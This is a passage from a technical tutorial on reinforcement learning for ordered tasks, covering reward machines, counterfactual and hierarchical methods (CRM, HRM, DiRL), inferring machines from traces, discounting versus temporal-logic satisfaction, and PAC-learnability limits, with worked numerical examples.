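Toro Icarte and colleagues remove this second source of waste with a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Because the machine's rules are known, CRM can work out after each real step what would have happened if the machine had been in any other state. It then updates the estimates for every machine state.

In the coffee task, suppose the agent is next to the office without coffee and steps inside. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

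| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Estimate for this step, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (what happened) | 0 | no coffee | 0, then 0 |
| Has coffee (counterfactual) | 1 | finished | 0, then 0.5 |

Ordinary Q-learning makes only the update in the first row, which teaches the agent that going to the office does not get it coffee. CRM also raises the estimate for delivering coffee from this spot. The next time the agent moves to this spot from the cell before it, CRM raises the estimate for making that move with coffee to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The agent may therefore already know the way to the office when it first finds coffee.

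Similarly, when the warehouse agent breaks the rule by shipping an uninspected item, it earns nothing, but the counterfactual update raises its estimated value of shipping an inspected one. Early violations therefore help the agent learn the correct order.

Tabular CRM keeps Q-learning's convergence guarantee. All the randomness in the product process comes from the environment, so a counterfactual step has the same probability as the real one, and the usual convergence proof applies. Some updates are for pairs of environment and machine states that can never occur, such as being at the scanner while still waiting to inspect. These updates waste time but do no harm in a table.

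CRM needs an "off-policy" learner, one that can learn from steps its current policy would not have taken. Q-learning and its neural-network descendants are off-policy. For the neural-network versions, the program adds the counterfactual steps to the stored experience the network learns from. An earlier version of CRM, called QRM, trained a separate network for each machine state. In the box of bouncing balls, QRM did about as well as CRM while using much smaller networks, but it was harder to implement.

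Hindsight experience replay, an older method, also rewrites experience. When the agent misses its target, the method stores the attempt again as if the place the agent reached had been the target. It cannot by itself express a task such as reaching a place while avoiding certain objects, because it changes only the goal. Olivieri and colleagues apply it on top of a product process built from their formulas. In continuous control, many conditions require a quantity to reach a target value, so the method has a natural target to replace when the reward is sparse.

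### One sub-policy per transition

Toro Icarte and colleagues' other method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), trains one sub-policy for each transition between machine states. It also trains a high-level policy that chooses among these sub-policies.

Suppose the task is to deliver both coffee and mail to the office, and the machine lets the agent collect them in either order. The machine has five transitions between different states: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and delivery. At the start, the high-level policy chooses between coffee and mail, and can learn to pick whichever is closer. The chosen sub-policy then controls the agent until the run ends or the machine changes state, at which point the high-level policy chooses again.

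Each sub-policy learns from the machine's reward plus a bonus for causing its own transition and, optionally, a penalty for causing a different one. Every real step updates all the sub-policies, as in CRM. The high-level policy learns from the machine's reward alone. It can only choose transitions that leave the current machine state, so it cannot choose delivery before the agent has collected anything. A badly trained sub-policy can still cause the wrong transition, for example by taking the agent across the dock on the way to the scanner.

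The bonus speeds up learning because the agent gets useful feedback before it finishes the whole task. But it also makes the sub-policies short-sighted. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the start and 8 from the office, and another is 4 steps from each. The sub-policy for getting coffee goes to the nearer machine because it collects its bonus sooner there. The trip then takes 10 steps and returns $0.9^{10} = 0.35$, while the trip through the other machine takes 8 and returns 0.43. More training doesn't help, since the sub-policy is already optimal for the reward it receives.

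The high-level policy can't correct this either, because it has only one "get coffee" option. If the designer gave the two coffee machines separate labels and separate states in the reward machine, there would be two sub-policies, and the high-level policy could learn to choose the better one. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law et al., 2023) calls policies of this kind "recursively optimal", meaning that each sub-policy is the best for its own sub-task but the overall policy may not be the best for the whole task.

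### Experiments with CRM and HRM

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated worlds. The office world had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, all without breaking a decoration. In each of 60 independent trials, the agent switched to the next task after every episode. CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally. HRM learned faster at first but levelled off below the optimum, and both did far better than plain Q-learning. When the agent trained only on delivering both items, CRM still ended up best, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller because it could no longer reuse experience from other tasks.

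They scored policies by average reward per step, relative to the best possible policy. This is a fairer measure of HRM's detours than discounted return is. If the best policy takes 100 steps and HRM's takes 104, HRM scores 0.96 by this measure, but only 0.66 by relative discounted return with a discount factor of 0.9.

The Minecraft-style world had ten tasks, and the researchers trained agents on ten random maps with six trials on each. To make an axe, for example, the agent had to get wood, use a workbench and then use a toolshed, picking up iron any time before the toolshed. Rewards were sparser in this world, and the gap was much larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless there.

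In the box of bouncing balls, positions and speeds are continuous, so a neural network replaced the table. Over ten maps with two trials each, CRM did best when agents trained on all ten tasks. It also reached better policies than the other methods when agents trained only on touching red, green and blue in strict order.

In the last world, HalfCheetah, the agent controls a simulated running robot by choosing how much force to apply to each of its six joints. Toro Icarte and colleagues used DDPG, a standard off-policy method for continuous actions. They designed one task to suit each of their methods and ran each task 20 times.

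In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between points A and B as often as it could, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged about 9 laps and HRM about 6. Plain DDPG on the product process was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days. HRM's sub-policies ran at full speed until they reached A or B and then overshot, while CRM learned to brake before the turn. CRM also benefited when the robot reached A by accident while trying to reach B, because it could learn the value of reaching A from a counterfactual step.

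In the other task, the robot had to pass B, C, D and E in turn and then reach F, and only F gave a large reward. Counterfactual steps add little, because no machine state gives the large reward until the robot is physically at F. HRM gives a bonus at every point on the way, and running at full speed is nearly the best policy anyway. HRM reached F in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM took about 120 in some runs but was unreliable.

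The automatic shaping described earlier helped both ordinary Q-learning and CRM in the two grid worlds but not in the continuous ones. It made HRM worse even in the grid worlds, and the researchers could not establish why.

Extra updates cost computing time. The average runtimes were as follows.

| Setting | Plain learner on the product | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
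| Minecraft-style, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Bouncing balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Bouncing balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

For a single task with a neural network, there was little or no overhead. On a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out parts, saving steps would matter more than the extra computing.

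### Planning over a graph of sub-goals

HRM learns by trial and error which transitions to choose. DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, chooses them by planning. It converts a SPECTRL specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of states where some sub-goal counts as reached, and each edge is the sub-task of getting from one region to another. An edge also includes any "ensuring" constraint. In the warehouse example, the edge to the scanner would have the constraint "without shipping", so an early shipment counts as a failure on that edge. Every path from the start to a final vertex satisfies the specification.

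DiRL then searches the graph for the path with the highest product of success probabilities.

1. Train a sub-policy for each edge that leaves the start, and estimate from test runs how often each succeeds.
2. Among the vertices not yet processed, take the one that the agent can reach with the highest probability.
3. Run the sub-policies along the best path to that vertex and collect the states in which they arrive.
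4. From those states, train a sub-policy for each edge that leaves the vertex, and estimate how often it succeeds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the vertex chosen in step 2 is a final one. Return the sub-policies along the best path to it.

This is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, except that the learner finds each edge's length only when the search needs it. An edge with success probability $P$ has length $-\log P$, so adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

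In an example from the DiRL paper, an agent must go to one of two rooms, $C_1$ or $C_2$, and then to a third, $B$, but $C_2$ has no direct path to $B$. Suppose that sub-policies reach $C_1$ with probability 0.9 and $C_2$ with probability 0.99. DiRL processes $C_2$ first and trains a sub-policy from there to $B$, which succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. The path through $C_2$ therefore succeeds with probability $0.99 \times 0.05$, or about 0.05. DiRL then processes $C_1$, from which a sub-policy reaches $B$ with probability 0.8. The path through $C_1$ succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so DiRL returns it.

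A learner that simply collects a reward for the first sub-goal can get stuck in $C_2$, because the reward for the two rooms is similar and nothing in the specification shows that the agent can continue from only one of them. Jothimurugan and colleagues call this "myopic learning" in their tutorial.

The designer's wording can change the graph even when two specifications accept the same runs. "(Achieve $C_1$ or achieve $C_2$); achieve $B$" gives separate vertices for the two rooms, while "Achieve ($C_1$ or $C_2$); achieve $B$" gives one vertex that covers both. DiRL would then train a single sub-policy to reach either room, and that sub-policy would tend to go to $C_2$.

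### DiRL's results on longer sequences

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a simulated building of 16 rooms. In each segment of a task, the agent had to reach one of two rooms and then a third, while avoiding obstacles. Tasks ranged from half a segment to four segments, which gave graphs with 2 to 16 edges. They ran each experiment ten times and compared DiRL with QRM and HRM, with and without counterfactual steps, and with three other methods.

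None of the other methods succeeded on tasks with more than one segment, while DiRL quickly found good policies for all of them. The number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also succeeded when the researchers blocked many of the doors. The reward based on a formula's score, which had taught a simulated arm to touch three goals in order, did badly here because its policy had no memory of the stage it was in.

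The results were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to approach a block, grasp it, lift it and take it to a goal. According to the tutorial, DiRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples for this kind of task. It also succeeded when the arm had a choice between two such tasks, though it took somewhat longer.

The earlier five-step example helps explain the linear growth. The agent got through each step one time in ten, so it needed about 100,000 attempts to complete the sequence. If it can practise each step separately, starting from where the previous one ended, it needs about 10 attempts for a first success at each step, or about 50 in total.

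But to practise that way, the agent must start in the middle of the task. DiRL assumes that a simulator can restart from any state it has already visited, an ability that an ordinary learner does not need. This ability may account for part of DiRL's advantage. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that, without such a simulator, the agent could reach each starting point by running its trained sub-policies, which would take extra steps.

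### What DiRL guarantees

The policy DiRL returns satisfies the specification with at least the probability of its path, which is 0.72 in the example. The true probability can be higher, because a run that misses $C_1$ might still reach $B$ through $C_2$. This lower bound assumes that the success rates on the edges are exact, but DiRL estimates them from samples.

The policy is not guaranteed to be the best one. Suppose the scanner stands in a bay with two entrances. The agent can always enter from the west, but then it reaches the dock only half the time. It succeeds in entering from the east 90 per cent of the time, and then it always reaches the dock. The sub-policy for "reach the scanner" maximises only the probability of reaching the scanner, so it uses the west entrance, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. DiRL will measure the low success rate on the next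 edge and search for another path, but this graph has none. DiRL also uses the same path for every run, although the best continuation may depend on where in a region the agent arrives.

In the scanner bay, a finer specification that required the east entrance would raise the success probability to 0.9. AutoSpec, Ambadkar's tool for refining specifications, works on the same kind of graph. It explores the environment, then either tightens the sub-task on an existing edge or adds new edges. Ambadkar reports that learners could solve more complex control tasks with the refined specifications.

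"Optimal" means different things for these methods. CRM converges to a policy with the highest discounted return under the machine's reward, so a needlessly long route is suboptimal. DiRL aims to maximize the probability of satisfying the specification, and a detour to the wrong coffee machine doesn't lower that probability unless time runs out. CRM's guarantee holds only when values are stored in a table. None of these methods is proven to converge to the best policy with neural networks.

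### When nobody has written the machine

All these methods start from a machine or a formula. If nobody has written one, a program can try to infer it from traces, as long as a separate signal marks when the agent has succeeded.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learn the machine while the agent trains. The agent begins with an almost empty machine. Whenever the machine does not accept the trace of a successful run, or accepts the trace of an unsuccessful one, the program adds that trace to a set of examples. A logic-based solver then searches for a machine that classifies all the examples correctly. If none exists with the current number of states, the program allows one more state. The result is therefore the smallest machine that fits the examples, within a limit on how complicated its transitions may be.

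The smallest machine can be too permissive. Suppose that in the warehouse the trace ab has succeeded, and that a and b have each appeared in unfinished runs. The machine for F(a ∧ F b) is one of the smallest that fit these traces, but it also accepts bab. The program corrects this only after an agent produces bab and receives no success signal. If runs with early shipments do receive the signal, the learned machine will accept them too. Learning a machine can reveal an order implicit in the reward, but it can't supply one that the reward lacks.

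Searching for an exact machine also takes a lot of computation, because the general problem is NP-complete. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues keep the search small by letting machines call other machines, as a program calls subroutines. They compared methods on a task that needs a machine with only four states and three transitions. Their method took 1.5 seconds when it could reuse a machine for part of the task, and 3.2 seconds otherwise. An earlier method that also searches for the smallest machine took 17 seconds. Two methods that search for a machine to predict the next label each took more than five minutes, and one of them produced machines with an average of 13 states and 93 transitions. Learning the machines for a family of crafting tasks took between 17 and 27 minutes.

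The agent also found its first successful traces in fewer episodes when it tried out sub-policies it had learned for simpler tasks. On one task in a grid with lava, an agent that moved at random needed 128 times as many episodes to find them.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, avoid the search. They point out that a machine inferred from too little exploration may be wrong, and that an agent trained with it may never find the best policy. Their agent gets only the names of the sub-tasks. A high-level policy picks the next sub-task from the current state and the list of sub-tasks completed so far, and it learns from the environment's own reward which sequences work. They report that it beat earlier methods, by a wider margin on harder tasks. The list supplies the memory that a machine would. However, the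 list records "coffee, mail" and "mail, coffee" as different histories even when the rest of the task is the same after both, so the agent may have to learn the same thing twice.

Until recently, methods for learning a machine needed a labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed learning the machine and the labelling function together as an open problem. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, 2026) solve a version of it by watching an expert. In the corridor, for example, an expert goes left from cell 2 before the inspection and right afterwards, so the two histories must have put the expert's machine in different states. Shehab and colleagues collect many such pairs of histories and use a solver to find a machine and a labelling that are consistent with all of them.

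On a grid of 16 cells, where the expert patrolled four rooms in order, the method recovered the machine and the rooms, apart from their names. It needed 414 million pairs of histories when it used every history of up to nine steps. A version that chose which histories to ask about needed about 292,000 pairs and took roughly one hour instead of two. Both versions require a model of the environment and the expert's exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation, not a practical tool.

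Toro Icarte and colleagues also left open the question of what to do when event detectors make mistakes, since it is then unclear which state the machine should be in. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this problem for both learning and running a machine.

### Choosing a method

For a small task with a finite number of states, tabular CRM is the natural first choice. It needs only a few more lines of code than Q-learning and keeps the same guarantee. In a grid world, the designer can also add automatic shaping. Plain learning on the product process is enough if the agent easily finds the whole sequence by chance, and it is the fallback when the learning algorithm is not off-policy.

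With neural networks, the choice between CRM and HRM depends on the task. CRM suits tasks in which the agent often does by accident what another stage requires, such as running laps. It is also the better choice when the way the agent finishes one stage affects the next. HRM suits long chains in which reaching each sub-goal as fast as possible is close to the best plan, and it often produces a usable policy sooner.

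DiRL's extra complexity is justified when the sequence is long, some sub-goals may be dead ends, and a simulator can restart from the middle of a run. It does not suit a patrol that repeats forever, because its graph has no loops. With either HRM or DiRL, the designer should look for sub-goals that the agent can reach in both good and bad ways, and give those ways separate labels or vertices.

Learning the machine from data makes sense when a reliable success signal exists but nobody can specify the steps. If somebody can, it is quicker to write the machine by hand or to have a language model draft it as Parac and Ardon do. The machine can then include a rule like "never ship before inspecting" without an agent first having to break that rule.

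## Discounting, endless tasks and the limits of guarantees

A reward machine gives no reward for a run that breaks the order, but an agent that maximises discounted reward may still risk breaking it. In the warehouse with the distant scanner, inspecting and then shipping takes 12 steps and returns 2.824 with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a shortcut past the dock cuts this to 8 steps, but the agent has a 30 per cent chance of skidding into the dock before it has inspected anything. The shortcut's expected return is 0.7 × 4.305 = 3.013, so the best policy takes it, and the satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0.7. The policy accepts this risk because discounting favours the four saved steps, not because of a fault in the machine or the training.

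### A fast route and a certain one

Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which the gap is much wider. The task is to reach a goal eventually, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. A fast route reaches the goal on the next step half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck permanently. A slow route leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability ε on each step. The fast route satisfies the task with probability 0.5, while the slow route satisfies it with probability 1 for any ε above 0, because the agent can keep trying until it reaches the goal.

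The expected discounted returns are

$$J_{\text{fast}}=\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{slow}}=\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the fast route returns 49.5 and the slow one about 8.9. A learner that maximizes discounted return therefore picks the fast route, even though it fails half the time. The slow route returns more only if ε exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.0101, which means an average wait of less than 99 steps.

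A higher discount factor would help. When ε is 0.001, any γ above 1/(1 + ε), about 0.999, makes the slow route the better one. But a designer who doesn't know ε can't tell how high γ must be, and changing the reward function won't solve the problem either. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some environments with unknown transition probabilities, no discounted reward machine is safe for the task "eventually reach the goal". Whatever machine and discount factor the designer picks, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the reward but not for the task. This remains true even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

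The proof compares two versions of an environment, and the designer must choose a reward without knowing which one the agent will face. In the first, the fast route always succeeds and the slow one never does, so a correct reward must give the fast route a higher return by some margin. Because of discounting, rewards after some step t are too small to close that margin. In the second version, the fast route very occasionally fails, and the slow route is certain to reach the goal but almost certainly takes more than t steps. The returns hardly change, so the fast route still has the higher return, even though only the slow route is now certain to succeed.

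The mismatch disappears when the reward for satisfying the specification always arrives at a fixed deadline, because discounting then multiplies the reward from every successful run by the same factor and can't change which policy is best. The agent must be able to observe how many steps remain, since the best action may depend on it.

A deadline changes the task, though. With ε = 0.001 and a deadline of 100 steps, the slow route succeeds only 9 per cent of the time, so the fast route is better. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the slow route succeeds 63 per cent of the time and is better.

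### Accepting a run that never ends

Some ordered tasks never end. For example, a guard robot may have to keep alternating between two zones. An automaton for finite traces accepts or rejects when the trace ends, so an endless trace needs a different rule. The usual one is Büchi acceptance, under which the automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses the example of an agent that must alternate between a yellow and a red zone forever and never enter a blue one. The formula is GF(y ∧ XF r) ∧ G¬b, where y, r and b stand for the colours. The automaton returns to its accepting state each time the agent completes a round, which may take five steps or five thousand, and moves to a permanent failure state if the agent enters the blue zone.

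Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some tasks. The formula FG y, for example, requires the agent to reach the yellow zone eventually and then stay there, but nothing in the run so far shows whether the current stay is the final one. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express this task using two parts. It starts in the first part and may jump to the second at any moment. In the second part, every transition is deterministic, and the run fails permanently if the agent is ever outside the yellow zone. The jump becomes an extra action in the product process, so the agent learns when to commit to staying in the zone.

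Researchers turned to these automata after trouble with an older kind, Rabin automata. A successful run of a Rabin automaton must repeat some transitions forever and eventually stop making others. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata to turn LTL formulas into rewards, giving positive rewards for the first kind of transition and negative rewards for the second. Hahn, Perez and colleagues showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this algorithm can fail to find an optimal policy, contrary to the original claim. A Büchi automaton is easier to turn into a reward because it has no transitions to penalise.

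An endless task also resembles the task of reaching a goal. An end component is a part of the product process that the agent can stay in forever while visiting every state in it repeatedly. If the component contains an accepting state, an agent that has entered it can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The highest possible probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching such a component. This is why much of the theory concerns reaching a goal, although most of the researchers who develop it care about richer tasks.

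### Rewards for an endless task

The obvious reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state, with ordinary discounting. Voloshin and colleagues use a choice between two patrols to show how this reward can fail. The safe patrol reaches an accepting state on every second step and never fails. With probability α, the risky patrol reaches an accepting state on every step; otherwise, it fails at the start. The table uses α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 and counts from the first accepting visit.

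| Measure | Safe patrol | Risky patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | **1** | 0.9 |
| Ordinary discounting | 50.3 | **90** |
| Average reward per step | 0.5 | **0.9** |
| Eventual discounting | **100** | 90 |

Under ordinary discounting, the risky patrol has the higher return whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). Raising the discount factor fixed the two-route example, but here it lowers this threshold towards one half, so the risky patrol has the higher return for more values of α. The reward depends on how often the agent completes a round, while the formula requires only that the rounds never stop.

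Eventual discounting, in the last row, is Voloshin and colleagues' remedy. Each accepting visit multiplies all later rewards by γ, and other steps leave them unchanged. A run with k accepting visits then returns

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

however long the gaps between visits. A patrol that never stops returns 1/(1 − γ), and a run that never reaches an accepting state returns 0. The method also handles the two routes correctly for any ε, giving the fast one 50 and the slow one 100.

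The remaining error comes from runs that do well for a long time and then fail. With γ = 0.99, a patrol that completes 200 rounds before it enters the blue zone gets 87 per cent of the return of a perfect patrol. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the best policy under eventual discounting falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most

$$2m\log(1/\gamma),$$

where m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. If m is 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.10. If m is 50, the bound is just over 1 and says nothing. With finitely many states and actions, m is finite, so some γ close enough to 1 is always good enough. But m depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. In continuous environments m may be infinite, because there can be policies that patrol for any length of time before failing.

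Eventual discounting also gives an agent no incentive to act quickly, because it earns the same return whether it finishes its round early or late. Some later methods, such as DeepLTL, discount every step instead.

Hahn and colleagues' own scheme adds a new goal state, and each accepting transition sends the run there with a small probability 1 − ζ. A run with k accepting transitions reaches the new goal with probability 1 − ζ^k, which equals Voloshin and colleagues' return multiplied by 1 − γ when ζ = γ. As ζ approaches 1, the probability of reaching the goal approaches the satisfaction probability. In 2020, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues published a third version, which uses one discount factor for accepting states and another for the rest.

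All these translations are correct only if the parameter is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities. Because the learning method is meant to avoid estimating those probabilities, nobody can certify a fixed choice in advance, as Chang and Bansal point out in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026).

The guarantees also don't extend far beyond small environments. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) derive rewards from a limit-deterministic automaton and prove that their learner approaches the highest satisfaction probability when the number of states is finite. They can also calculate that probability during training. For continuous states, they use neural networks and have only experimental evidence. Voloshin and colleagues also have only experimental evidence for their continuous tasks,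 which include driving a simulated car round a track. They judged success on these tasks by looking at the trajectories, since estimating the satisfaction probability of such a policy is an open problem.

### Average reward

Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal. A reward machine gives 1 on every step after the agent reaches the goal, so the long-run average is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The expected average therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal.

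It doesn't work in general for "visit b infinitely often". In the table, the risky patrol has the higher average, which is a counterexample to the simplest reward. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only the labels fails in some environment. They leave open whether a designer who knows an environment's states and actions, but not its probabilities, could build a suitable machine for it.

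In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) obtain a working translation by restricting both the environment and the task. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other (a "communicating" environment), and the task must be one that no finite stretch of bad behaviour can spoil (absolute liveness). Under these conditions the satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1. A case like the risky patrol cannot arise, because nothing the agent does can permanently ruin its chances.

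The product process may not be communicating even if the environment is, because an automaton can have states with no way back. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct reward machines that keep it communicating. Their agent learns continuously, without being reset to a starting point, which suits a robot working in a real building. In their tests it reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed. A designer can also add a second goal, such as saving energy, which the agent pursues only among the policies that satisfy the formula.

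The restriction to absolute liveness excludes some ordered tasks. It allows "Visit A and later B, again and again" but not "Never ship before inspecting", because one early shipment breaks that rule permanently. Kazemi and colleagues observe that Fφ qualifies for any formula φ. If φ is a ban on uninspected shipments, Fφ requires the agent to obey the ban only from some point on, so earlier violations don't count.

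### Putting the discount into the logic

A designer can change what the formula means instead of looking for a reward that matches it. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a discounted temporal logic in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. Its operators carry a discount factor λ below 1, and its formulas have values between 0 and 1. "Eventually p" is worth λ^n if p first holds at step n. "Always p" is worth 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n. "And" takes the lower of two values.

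These scores can lead to odd compromises. Suppose the agent should eventually reach p and always stay in q, but can't do both. With λ = 0.99, the two scores cross at about step 69, so the best policy is to stay in q for 69 steps and then leave to reach p as quickly as possible.

Discounting is more worrying for a safety rule, because it strongly discourages early violations but barely discourages late ones. With the same λ, an agent that first breaks an "always" rule at step 500 scores 0.993, compared with 1 for an agent that never breaks it.

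In return, a learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy, with high confidence, from a number of samples fixed in advance, a guarantee that is impossible for ordinary LTL. If all the operators share one discount factor, a reward machine reproduces the formula's value exactly, and standard methods apply. If the discount factors differ, the optimal policy may need infinite memory, and how to compute it is an open question even when the environment is known.

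### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer picks a tolerance and a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must then return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within the tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples it uses may depend on the tolerance, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

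In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "a now and at the next step" meets this condition. None of the five readings of "a, then b" in the section on formulas meets it, because on an endless trace the deciding inspection or shipment can always come later. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for reaching a goal or for staying safe.

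Yang and colleagues' argument uses two environments that look the same until a rare transition occurs. The agent starts in state g and must eventually reach state h. In the first environment, action 1 moves it to h with probability p, and action 2 moves it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise it stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. In each, the best policy always takes the action that can lead to h, and it succeeds with probability 1. A policy that always takes the other action never succeeds, and one that tosses a coin at each step succeeds half the time.

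While the agent remains in g, it learns nothing about which environment it is in. The probability that it sees no other transition in N tries is at least (1 − p)^N, and in that case no learner can do better than guess. In at least one of the two environments, it will then be wrong with probability at least one half. To keep the failure rate at or below δ, the learner needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

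For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

To extend this to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every formula without a fixed horizon has an endless trace on which, after any number of steps, some continuation could still change whether the formula holds. They label the states of the two environments so that whether the formula holds depends on whether the agent gets from g to h.

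The argument does not apply to discounted reward, but only because discounting can make a policy that never completes the task count as nearly optimal. Suppose reaching h earns a single reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million. Even the right action then has an expected return of only about 0.0001, so a learner that picks the wrong action and never reaches h loses almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt, on this pair of environments. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often each algorithm found a nearly optimal policy. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. A designer watching one of these algorithms train can't tell which p applies, or therefore when the algorithm has had enough samples.

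The theorem concerns the worst case over all environments. It rules out any guarantee, given without knowing the environment, that a certain amount of training will be enough. An agent may still learn to inspect and ship in a corridor where every move succeeds.

### Ways round the theorem

One way to get a guarantee is to know something about the environment. If an engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the lower bound stops rising at 1,600 samples, and algorithms with PAC guarantees exist. Algorithms with PAC guarantees also exist if the engineer knows the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Such facts are easier to obtain for a machine with documented failure rates than for a robot working among people.

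A designer can also accept a weaker objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a horizon beyond which the rest of the run can't change the score by more than that tolerance. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, and so does Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues' scheme with its parameters fixed. The guarantee then covers the discounted score, but the difference between that score and the satisfaction probability remains unknown.

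Ashok and colleagues published an algorithm in 2019 that instead returns a policy and a bound on its error when the time budget runs out. The bound may be 1, which is uninformative.

Two papers from 2026 drop the fixed number of samples and require only that the learner eventually succeeds. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2^k and collects enough samples to get within 1/2^k of the best satisfaction probability, with a failure rate of 1/2^k. The assumption may be wrong in early stages, but if the true minimum is one in a million, for example, it holds from stage 20 onwards. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The failure rates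 have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

The learner never identifies that stage. Still, the result is stronger than the first of its kind for LTL, which Le and colleagues obtained in 2024 by solving a series of problems with discount factors approaching 1. Their policies' probability of satisfying the formula approaches the maximum but may never reach it.

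Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm has to store an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. For a product process with 10,000 states and four actions, that could mean 400 million numbers. Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, stores one value and one counter for each state-action pair, or 80,000 numbers. Quasar is Q-learning without the discount. It fixes the value of the goal at 1 and the value of every dead end at 0, and moves every other estimate towards the best estimate for the next state. In the two-route example, its estimates converge to 0.5 and 1 whatever ε is.

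Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks the errors at every update. Chang and Bansal show that, without a discount, the errors still shrink when weighted by the expected time until the run ends. This requires every run to end, so the environment must have no region, apart from the final states, where the agent can stay forever. A warehouse floor is full of such regions, since an agent can always step back and forth between two cells. In theory, each region can be merged into a single state first, but that requires knowing which moves are possible. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version of Quasar that replays each run backwards found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

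For many ordered tasks, the simplest solution is a fixed deadline, which requires no knowledge of the probabilities. Suppose the agent in the two environments has 1,000 steps to reach h. If p is one in a million, even the right action reaches h in only about one run in 1,000, so choosing the wrong action lowers the probability of satisfying the task by only about 0.001. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent will see the rare transition within a manageable number of runs. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the deadline and the error tolerance, both of which the designer chooses.

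## Training one agent for many ordered tasks

A policy trained on one product process works only for that task, because its input includes the machine's state, such as "waiting" or "inspected", which has no meaning in another task's machine. If items must now also be weighed before inspection, the agent has to train again, even though it can already find the scanner and the dock.

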